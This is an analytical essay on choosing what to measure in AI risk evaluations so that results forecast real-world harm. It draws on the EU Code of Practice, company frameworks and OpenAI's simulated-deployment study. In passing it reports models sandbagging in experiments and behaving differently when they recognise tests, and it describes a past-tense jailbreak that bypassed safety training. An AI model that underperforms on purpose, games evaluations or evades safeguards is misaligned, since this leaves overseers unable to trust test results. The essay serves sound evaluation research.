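# Choosing What to Measure in AI Risk Evaluations That Forecast Real-World Outcomes

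## Outcomes, measurements and the step between them

AI evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and outside researchers run to learn what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and many take place before *deployment*, meaning the release of a model to users or its use inside the company that built it. Some evaluations only rank models against one another. Others support predictions, for example that a model will rarely give dangerous medical advice or that it will not help many people break into computer networks.

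The *target outcome* is the event or rate that such a claim concerns. Evaluators cannot observe it before deployment because it has not happened yet, so they record a *measured quantity* instead, such as a test score, the share of answers that break a rule, or the time a task takes. A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for an unobservable target outcome, and its usefulness depends on how closely the two are correlated.

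### From capability to harm

Harm is usually several steps away from anything in a test. Suppose the worry is that a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, will destroy a company's records. The first two steps are the model's *capability*, which is what it can do when it is trying and properly set up, and its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. Next come people's use of the model, the incident itself, and the resulting harm. An evaluator can measure at any of these steps.

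| Link | In the example | What an evaluator can record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The agent can find and erase a database | Success rate when a tester orders it to, on an isolated machine |
| Propensity | It erases data without asking while tidying up | Share of ordinary clean-up tasks in which it does so |
| Use | Companies give it write access to live records | Share of customers who grant that access |
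| Incident | An agent erases live records | Reported cases per million tasks |
| Harm | The company has no backup | Money lost, days of outage |

Where the worry is misuse, a person supplies the bad intent, and the propensity that matters is the model's readiness to comply.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. This first distinction also affects how each is modelled. In the usual statistical model of capability, the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, $a$ is the steepness of the transition and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an agent's tendency to ask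 permission is too weak if it deletes files without asking, which is dangerous, and too strong if it asks about every temporary file, which makes it useless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity is within a range that depends on the task.

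They tried this on six families of language models, which they pushed towards or away from traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Propensities estimated on one benchmark (a standard set of test items) predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Predictions were better when they used both capability and propensity than when they used either alone. The experimenters induced these mild traits on purpose, and it is an open question whether the method would work as well for a dangerous tendency that arose by itself in training.

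A capability result alone leaves most of the steps leading to a real-world outcome unmeasured. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a successful demonstration doesn't establish when the system will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences. Measurements of later steps are closer to the target outcome, but they become available later. Incident counts, for example, come close to measuring the outcome itself, but they arrive too late to inform the decision whether to release the model.

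In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark result to estimate a platform's yearly legal liability. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, includes a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of the jailbroken requests that concerned copyright. Yu and colleagues multiplied that rate by the share of real queries with a jailbreak pattern (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (about 0.2%), the yearly queries on a platform with a thousand daily users (about 3.65 million) and a typical court award ($31,591). The result is an expected liability of roughly $10,000 a year.

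Only the 0.6% comes from testing the model. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject, because no figure exists for copyright alone. The award is an average on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which would be about 13 times higher if the awards follow a lognormal distribution. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration. It illustrates well that a *risk model*, a chain of steps with a number on each, can be wrong by a factor of ten at a step that no AI evaluation measures.

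### The mix of contexts

The most useful piece of arithmetic in the subject is short. Divide everything people do with a model into contexts, so that each interaction belongs to exactly one. Then

$$R=\sum_c w_c\,p_c ,$$

where $R$ is the rate of some behaviour in deployment, $w_c$ is the share of use that falls in context $c$, and $p_c$ is the chance of the behaviour in that context. This is an identity and holds for any division into contexts. All the difficulty lies in learning the $w$'s and the $p$'s.

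Some invented numbers show what it does. Suppose 1% of contexts are hard and the model fails in 20% of them, while the other 99% are easy and it fails in 0.01%. The deployment rate is

$$0.01\times 0.20+0.99\times 0.0001=0.0021,$$

or about 0.21%. A test consisting only of hard contexts gives 20%, which is 95 times too high. A test consisting only of easy ones gives 0.01%, about 21 times too low. Both tests measure their own $p_c$ perfectly, and both are useless as forecasts until someone supplies the weights. The weights also matter more than they look. If hard contexts make up 2% of use instead of 1%, the deployment rate nearly doubles, to 0.41%, with no change in the model at all.

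The mix of hard and easy contexts can reverse a ranking. A second model that fails in 10% of hard contexts and 0.2% of easy ones would fail half as often as the first model on the hard test, but more often in use, at 0.30%.

Yu and colleagues propose a simple version of the same weighting for safety benchmarks, which multiplies one minus the refusal rate by the prevalence of that kind of request among real users. They took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The model refused similar shares of the benchmark's requests for sexual content (80.6%) and those involving violence or extremism (84.8%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries and violence or extremism 0.79%, so the weighted figures are 1.15% and 0.12%, almost a factor of ten apart. For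 self-harm, with a refusal rate of 97.8% and a prevalence of 0.05%, the weighted figure is about 0.001%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users. The sexual requests people actually send may also be much tamer than those in a benchmark built to provoke refusals, so $p_c$ and $w_c$ may describe different contexts.

Two models with the same failure rate can cause different amounts of harm if one reaches more people. In a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below their threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated the burden of potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic one, chiefly because they estimated that OpenAI's platform reaches 59% of teenagers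 and Anthropic's reaches 3%. The inputs are rough, and for a third model the published number of interactions does not follow from the stated formula, but it is hard to dispute that the estimated burden is larger for the OpenAI model.

The identity also helps to sort out what can go wrong between test and deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test:

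- Statistical sufficiency requires enough trials to tell a real difference from noise, which is a matter of estimating each $p_c$ well.
- Distributional validity requires test inputs that represent the inputs in deployment, so that the weights are right.
- Structural generalization requires that good results extend beyond the particular prompts in the test.

Evaluators use simulated deployment, running the model on realistic traffic, largely to get the weights right. This does not by itself help meet the last condition. A model violates that condition if it recognises a test and behaves differently there (*evaluation awareness*).

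### Forecasts, existence proofs and upper bounds

Evaluators often base the wrong kind of claim on a result. The identity helps distinguish three kinds. A *forecast* is an estimate of $R$. An *existence proof* shows only that the model can do something, meaning that $p_c$ is above zero in at least one context. An *upper bound* is a value that $R$ will not exceed.

One reproducible failure is enough for an existence proof. Kaur puts the strength of this evidence at $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the testing procedure reports a failure the model cannot produce. If that chance is 1%, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a model that misbehaves once in a million tries will almost always pass an ordinary test. The *International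 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, also notes that it is hard to prove a system cannot do something dangerous, since performance depends so much on the examples and prompts in the test. It adds that the risk may still be high when red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, find none.

A test that finds no failures can support an upper bound on the failure rate. If an evaluator draws 1,000 conversations at random from real use and finds no failures, rates above about 0.3% are implausible at the usual 95% confidence level. The invented model above, with its 0.21% rate, would show no failures in such a test about 12% of the time. A large service could therefore have thousands of failures a day despite this result, so a company would be wrong to report it as a forecast of zero.

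Testing hard contexts can also give an upper bound on $R$, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. If the hard contexts are the worst ones in which the model will be used, $R$ is at most 20%, whatever the weights. This bound is too loose to help much in predicting how many failures will occur, but it could settle a decision if a 20% failure rate would be tolerable. Relying on it requires knowing that no worse context exists, which is hard to know because users are inventive.

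### Construct validity and predictive validity

In psychological testing, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Predictive validity* is how well the measured quantity forecasts the target outcome. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of treating predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity in a broad sense. The distinction is useful in forecasting because a test can have either without the other.

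A test of whether a model can write working attack code may measure that skill accurately and still fail to forecast attacks, if the number of attacks depends on how many criminals choose to try. Bengio and colleagues describe what may be a similar case. Researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The benchmarks may have measured knowledge correctly, but they did not measure how the models used that knowledge when a user held a mistaken belief.

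A measure can also forecast well despite poor construct validity, and this reverse case is easier to overlook. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that scores on safety benchmarks may mostly reflect a model's general capability. Such a score would be a poor measure of safety, but it could still forecast incidents well for years if more capable models happened to cause fewer of them. The forecast would then fail without warning once a developer built a very capable model with bad tendencies. A proxy that has worked for unknown reasons is most likely to fail when the systems change, and AI systems change every few months.

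### What current tests measure

Two large reviews have surveyed how researchers build benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445. The automatic screening probably excluded some relevant papers, since its F1 score, which penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, was 84% on a sample of 50 papers with human labels.

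Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but a benchmark could qualify if its creators merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The item closest to predictive validity is a comparison with a more realistic setting, which 31.2% included.

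Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, with moderate agreement: the mean kappa was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between 53% and 45% is therefore too small to rely on, but complete real-world tasks would still be scarce even if many papers were miscoded. The corpus also stops in 2024, before much of the recent work on testing agents.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 143 (68%) relied on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and 166 (79%) used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. They also argue that benchmark scores are not calibrated against real-world outcomes, so halving a toxicity score would not necessarily halve the harm. This is their judgement of the literature, and they give no count for it.

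Yu and colleagues' method is better suited to finding patterns than to estimating how common they are. They searched conference proceedings and preprints by keyword, coded the benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped yielding new themes (at about 160), and continued to 210 as a check. A sample collected this way is not random. One author coded each benchmark and another cross-checked it, but their account of the coding includes no agreement statistic, and they ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. Still, single-turn tests are the norm unless the 68% figure is far too high.

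Both reviews counted design features that make prediction more or less likely, but neither checked whether any benchmark's scores predicted anything. A single-turn test could in principle forecast well. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute this gap to benchmarks that miss the skill in question (for example, multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts), to the weak link between scores and behaviour in use, and to failures that no tester thought of. In one such failure, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

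Scores can overstate or understate what a model will do in practice. They tend to overstate practical usefulness, partly because test questions leak into training data. But models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments, which would make a dangerous capability look smaller than it is. Bengio and colleagues also report a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They don't give a failure rate, so we can't tell whether the benchmark forecast was badly wrong or about right.

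## Why evaluators are asked to forecast specific outcomes

A developer's decision whether to release a newly trained model depends on a prediction about the harm the model might cause. Some current rules and policies require developers to estimate that harm, while others only require them to establish what the model can do, and nobody has to explain how that ability would lead to harm.

### What the current texts require

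The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires every signatory to assess at least four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they test the model, build a risk model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Product-safety standards already define risk by these two quantities, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

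AI companies started from capability instead. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, paired levels of capability with safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such company frameworks later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Current frameworks include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules.

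| Text | What a developer has to establish | Outcome or capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, risk estimates | "the probability and severity of harm" | Outcome |
| European Commission, risk tiers | Whether the model has reached a tier "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Capability |
| European Commission, timelines | When a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Future capability |
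| OpenAI, governance framework | Severity and probability of harm, by way of capability tiers | Outcome in name, mostly capability in practice |
| OpenAI, "High" level of preparedness | Whether a capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Capability |
| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | That small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | Outcome, without a number |
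| Anthropic, automated AI research | Whether models could replace its research staff, or AI progress has doubled in speed | Capability, or an observed outcome |

The EU code requires both capability tiers and estimates of harm, and the tiers have the firmer place in the release decision. Signatories must define the tiers by capability and may add risk estimates to the definition. They must also take their estimates of harm into account, but an estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", which is not a prediction anyone could check. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the estimation step a major advance and describes it as quantifying probability and severity, although the code allows numbers without requiring them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would bring the model's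 behaviour into the decision but not the harm that might result.

OpenAI's governance framework has the same gap between the stated target and the measurement. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of such harm for three of the four European risks. Where practicable, it uses tiers that describe what a model might be able to do or help someone do, and its tests before release "measure proxies" for those tiers. For example, a model reaches the middle biological and chemical tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Estimating the probability of 50 deaths from that result would also require estimates of how many novices would try and how many would succeed.

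OpenAI's release decisions already depend on judgements of this kind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" means that a model could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. The finding is about what Astra may be able to do, and it isn't enough to estimate how often attacks would happen.

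Anthropic's current policy has moved towards *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its setting. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead. The argument often concludes with an outcome, such as no significant rise in the likelihood of catastrophe. But Anthropic does not quantify "significant", and these are recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Its Risk Reports apply similar reasoning to its own systems. In the first report under the new policy, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk those systems pose, given their capabilities and the safeguards around them.

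Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because an observed outcome can meet it. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth, as much as in two ordinary years. This test directly measures the acceleration people worry about, but the acceleration has already begun by the time anyone observes it. That is presumably why Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects.

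### Ngo's case against forecasting outcomes

Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that much work on evaluations exists because something must be done and evaluations are something. He offers this as a concern and not a firm conclusion. He judges a proposed evaluation by whether:

- evaluators can measure the quantity with scientific rigour;
- it gives a signal across scales, so that it registers order-of-magnitude improvements as well as the crossing of a threshold;
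- it concerns a clearly worrying capability, such as hacking or deception;
- it motivates a useful response.

Real-world outcomes are hard to forecast rigorously because a model's economic or scientific impact depends on the society that receives it and on how people deploy it, and both keep changing. Ngo concludes that predictions of such impact from tests of the model alone will often be worthless. Tests of a model can supply the $p_c$ in the identity $R=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$, but not the $w_c$.

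This objection seems right for the outcomes he names. It is much less convincing for the share of a chat service's answers that will break a rule next month, because the operator can estimate the weights from last month's traffic. The objection gets stronger as the outcome gets further removed from the model. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation fits this pattern, since the company considers many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better suited to monitoring after release than to evaluation before it. Signatories of the EU code must still estimate the probability of manipulation, which is one of four risks for which the code requires this.

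Ngo also argues that risk forecasts have so many free parameters that a forecaster can get almost any result, so the forecast turns a vague impression into a credible-looking number. For example, a hypothetical risk model might multiply five quantities, each of which experts know only to within a factor of 3 in either direction. A forecaster who picks the most alarming defensible value for every quantity gets a result $3^5=243$ times the central estimate, and one who picks the most reassuring values gets a result 243 times lower than the central estimate. Their results differ by a factor of about 59,000, though both used only defensible values.

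However, unintentional errors partly cancel. If each of the five inputs has a 90% range of a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range of the product is a factor of $3^{\sqrt5}\approx 12$ in either direction. That range is wide, but it would still distinguish a risk of one death from a risk of a million. So the free parameters matter most when the forecaster can choose the inputs after seeing the answer, or publishes a headline number without its range. Fixing the inputs beforehand, or having someone else choose them, removes much of the problem. Neither helps if every expert errs in the same direction, because those errors don't cancel.

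Ngo's evidence is the "bio anchors" report, which forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI training with the computation done by brains and evolution. He thinks its critics were right because so many people have since abandoned 30-year timelines. This change of opinion is weak evidence about the method, since a forecast with a wide range can remain sound even if its median shifts a lot. The example also concerns decades of technological progress, so it has little bearing on forecasts of incidents in the next six months.

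Measuring capability instead of forecasting outcomes also involves arbitrary choices. Ngo notes that each such choice makes it easier to engineer an evaluation's result, and he recommends simple tests for that reason. But even with a simple test, someone has to choose the score at which a company withholds its model, and that choice depends on an unstated belief about how much harm would follow from releasing it.

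His demand for a signal across scales is easier to defend, and it applies directly to the EU code, which requires signatories to estimate when a future model will pass the next tier. If their only test is whether a model can complete an entire cyberattack, every model scores zero until one succeeds, and there is no trend to extrapolate. A graded measure, such as the number of stages completed, can show progress before then. But a measure can rise steadily for years without any known relation to harm.

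### The case for starting from the outcome

The practical argument for operationalising a risk (defining it so that people can measure it) is that it helps people act. Few developers want to cause harm, but they disagree about how large the risks are and what form they will take. A measurement gives developers who are willing to act a reason to spend money on prevention and puts political pressure on the others. Researchers can also start measuring before the danger is real. To study whether a very capable system would fool its supervisors, for example, they can test whether today's models exploit the mistakes of hurried crowd workers.

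Financial history offers some evidence that measurement can provide early warnings. By December 2005, well before the 2008 crisis, American subprime mortgages issued six months earlier already had unusually high rates of missed payments. The crisis happened anyway, so the example is weaker evidence that measurement leads people to act. It was also chosen in hindsight, which leaves out cases where indicators rose and no crisis followed.

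This argument is more compatible with Ngo's position than it first appears. It is a reason to measure something definite about a risk, which can be a precursor or a laboratory analogue, but not a reason to publish a probability of catastrophe.

A separate argument for publishing probabilities is that they reveal disagreement and are specific enough to be wrong. Two assessors may both call a risk "moderate" when one means 1% and the other means 30%. If each gives a probability for every step of a risk model, they may find that they agree about the AI's abilities and disagree only about how many criminals would use it. This is an improvement on the wording of the company frameworks, even if the final number is inaccurate.

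Numerical forecasts are harder to prove wrong when the event is rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% on the lower forecast and 95.1% on the higher, so five such years would multiply the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only about 1.05, even though the two differ tenfold. A risk model that gives only a final probability of disaster is therefore almost as hard to refute as one that calls the risk "moderate". A model is easier to refute if it also predicts an earlier and more frequent step, such as the number of attempted misuses that a company will detect next year.

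### Predicting whatever can be predicted

Researchers could start with a less ambitious aim than forecasting harm. They cannot reliably predict whether a model will be able to do a task, which training or prompting methods will improve its performance, or when a new ability will appear. They could try to predict any of these from something else they have measured, even if the result is not what they ultimately want to know. Sciences have often accumulated small successes this way. Early weather forecasters similarly chose to predict a variable they could calculate rather than the rain and storms people cared about.

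This approach is hard to reconcile with using evaluations to establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Showing that a model can do something is much easier than establishing a bound that covers every prompt, tool and training method, and it may be enough to make governments respond. Aircraft safety does not depend on universal claims either. Engineers design a plane for a known range of temperatures, speeds and loads, and airlines stay within that range. Developers could similarly restrict a model to settings in which they have strong evidence that it behaves well. The analogy is imperfect because a few variables describe most of what matters to a plane, while the settings in which people use language models differ in far more ways.

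The reply in favor of upper bounds is that people will treat a clean result as evidence of safety, particularly when a release depends on it, even if evaluators say they are only looking for demonstrations. Evaluators should therefore prepare for that interpretation from the start. On this view, the aircraft standard is itself a bound, for example that a wing material fails at most once in 10 million flight miles within a given temperature range. Language models have more conditions to cover, so evaluators should try more elaborate tests before concluding that the task is hopeless.

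The reply is persuasive about incentives, since a company under commercial pressure has good reason to present "we found nothing" as "it is safe". But it does not show that a useful bound is obtainable, and nobody knows whether one is. The more modest aim, "predict what you can", gives no guidance on why a particular prediction would help forecast the target outcome. Without that explanation, researchers could become very good at predicting one benchmark from another and learn nothing about harm.

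### The assumptions behind a forecast

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to write down and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Developers usually identify routes to harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. To anticipate future models, they test for precursors, which are abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, basic programming should appear before the skill of hiding a back door in complicated code. The paper lists three assumptions for existing models and seven for future ones, and assesses whether developers could justify each.

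| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
| --- | --- |
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomy |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for autonomy |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full capability | Perhaps for misuse, if they have better access than users; unclear how for autonomy |
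| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route open to the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomy |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | As for proxy tasks on existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot develop without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have fully drawn out the precursors | As for capability in existing models |
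| Enough training compute separates precursor from danger | Not robustly |
| Developers track everything that raises capability | Possibly, with honest reporting |
| Evaluators' capability forecasts are accurate | No track record exists |

The assumption about proxy tasks is stricter than a correlation. Let $D$ be success at the dangerous task and $A$ success at the proxy. Then

$$P(D)=P(D\text{ and }A)+P(D\text{ and not }A).$$

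A low success rate on the proxy limits only the term that contains $A$. To conclude that $P(D)$ is low, the evaluator must also know that a model almost never does the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. A proxy could correlate closely with danger across many past models and still miss a model that does the dangerous task by a different method. Barnett and Thiergart worry about this case with autonomous systems.

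The assumption about training compute affects how often developers should test. A developer that tests each time training compute triples is certain to catch the precursor first only if the dangerous ability needs at least three times as much compute as the precursor. Testing more often reduces the gap in compute required, but it doesn't help if both abilities appear together. No method exists for predicting the size of the gap.

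Barnett and Thiergart would have outside experts review developers' justifications for their assumptions, and would halt development if the justifications are inadequate or the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger. They present this as a practical transparency measure, but they also say that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous systems. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore stop development of any model for which autonomy is a serious concern. Some people would welcome that result, but the proposal would then need to be defended as a halt, and the defence would have to say how much certainty is enough. Barnett and Thiergart require the assumptions for high-risk systems to hold with "very high probability", but they give no figure.

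The list also omits some of what an outcome forecast needs. All ten assumptions concern whether a model has, or will soon have, a dangerous ability, and none concerns how people will use the model or how much damage will follow. The EU code partly fills this gap. In the reports that accompany a model, signatories must explain their assumptions about how people will use it and describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold.

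### Scoring developers on their own predictions

A regulator could try to create the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a GovAI proposal by Chan, suggests giving a forecaster the results of some evaluations and asking it to predict the results of others. In the main example, a developer applies for a licence to release a model. The regulator builds a new set of tests in the same category as the developer's own, perhaps with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail. The developer, working in a monitored room where it can't run the model on the tests, predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator might require more testing, impose stricter monitoring or block the release.

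Chan's sign of poor understanding on yes-or-no questions, accuracy close to 50%, works only if successes and failures are about equally common. If the model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer that always answers "yes" scores 90% even if it understands nothing. His alternative standard is better. It compares the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. The number of tests also matters. With 100 independent, evenly balanced questions, a developer guessing at random will get 59 or more right about 4% of the time.

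Incentives are harder to fix. Underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the answer, or penalising developers who overestimate consistently. The regulator could also ask for probabilities and penalise the squared error. A developer that believes success has a 70% chance then expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%, so it does best by reporting what it believes. This works only if the developer cares about nothing but its score, and a developer that wants a licence also cares about how its predictions will affect the regulator's decisions.

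Chan concedes that running more evaluations might be cheaper and just as informative. He also notes that everyone may be equally bad at these predictions, so scoring individual developers would add little. A more basic limit is that the predictions are both based on tests and checked against tests. Failure to predict test results is good evidence that a developer cannot predict real use, but success is weaker evidence that it can, because the model might recognise tests and behave well in them. Chan's proposal also covers how behaviour changes between conditions but not which conditions users will create, so it can improve estimates of $p_c$ but not of $w_c$.

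Scoring predictions against real use would address both problems, and the EU code already provides a use for the results. When signatories set the safety margin for a release decision, they must consider the uncertainty in their assessments, and one of the code's examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The data needed for scoring may also become available. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office discussed with the code's signatories how information on real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations. A developer that had recorded its predictions before release could check them against that information, at least for events that happen often enough to be counted.

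## Measuring how often a model misbehaves in simulated use

A developer can also check its predictions against what happens after release, which Chan's proposal leaves out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast the *misbehaviour rate* of new ChatGPT models, then measured the actual rate after release. This rate is the share of a model's replies in which a defined unwanted behaviour occurs, such as inventing a fact or producing banned sexual content.

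### How the simulation works

The method tests a new model on real conversations that people had with its predecessor. It has five steps:

1. The evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying details. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live product.
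3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The evaluators add any new kinds to their list and freeze a *grader* for each behaviour, which is a language model with fixed written instructions for spotting it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the evaluators run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

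Random sampling takes care of the weights in the identity $R=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$. A kind of conversation that makes up 1% of use will make up about 1% of the sample, so nobody has to estimate its share. If each context is a prefix $h$, the two rates are

$$\text{forecast}=\sum_h w_h^{\text{old}}\,\tilde p_h,\qquad \text{outcome}=\sum_h w_h^{\text{new}}\,p_h .$$

Here $w_h^{\text{old}}$ and $w_h^{\text{new}}$ are the shares of use with prefix $h$ before and after the release. The new model's chance of misbehaving after that prefix is $\tilde p_h$ in the simulation and $p_h$ in the live product. Apart from sampling noise, the forecast can be wrong only if people use the new model differently from the old one or the simulated environment changes how the new model behaves.

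The forecast and the outcome are both measured in incidents per 100,000 replies by the same graders, so anyone can score the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave 36.5 incidents of harassment per 100,000 replies and the graders later found 63.4, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7.

Scores on most safety tests can't be read directly as forecasts of how often a model will misbehave in use. OpenAI's usual test for banned content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced banned sexual content in 6.7% of its replies to them, but in only 0.11% of its replies in use. To turn such scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a conversion for each category using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on non-violent wrongdoing, which converted to a forecast of 0.7 incidents per 100,000. The actual rate in use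 was 11.4 per 100,000.

### How well the forecasts did

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The study tracks 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool returned.

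The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these revised forecasts, not all of which were made before the release.

#### Direction of change

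The simplest prediction to test is whether a behaviour becomes more or less common with the new model. The team made this prediction by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the 92% figure without saying that it covers only the large changes.

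Extremist content accounts for much of this gap. No model produced any on the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted a tie three times, and the team counted each tie as a miss. Without this category, the simulation correctly predicts the direction of 9 of the 10 large changes, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts, and 17 of all 24 changes, compared with 16. The lack of signal for a whole category is a real weakness of the older test, but there are too few comparisons to show that simulation predicts direction better where both methods give a signal.

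The 92% is also hard to use because, before a release, a developer knows which changes the simulation predicts but not which real rates will change a lot. It is more useful to know how often large predicted changes are in the right direction. In the published figures for disallowed content, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them. This is encouraging, though the sample is small.

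#### The rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every behaviour will be exactly as common as it was with GPT-5.2, does about as well on GPT-5.4.

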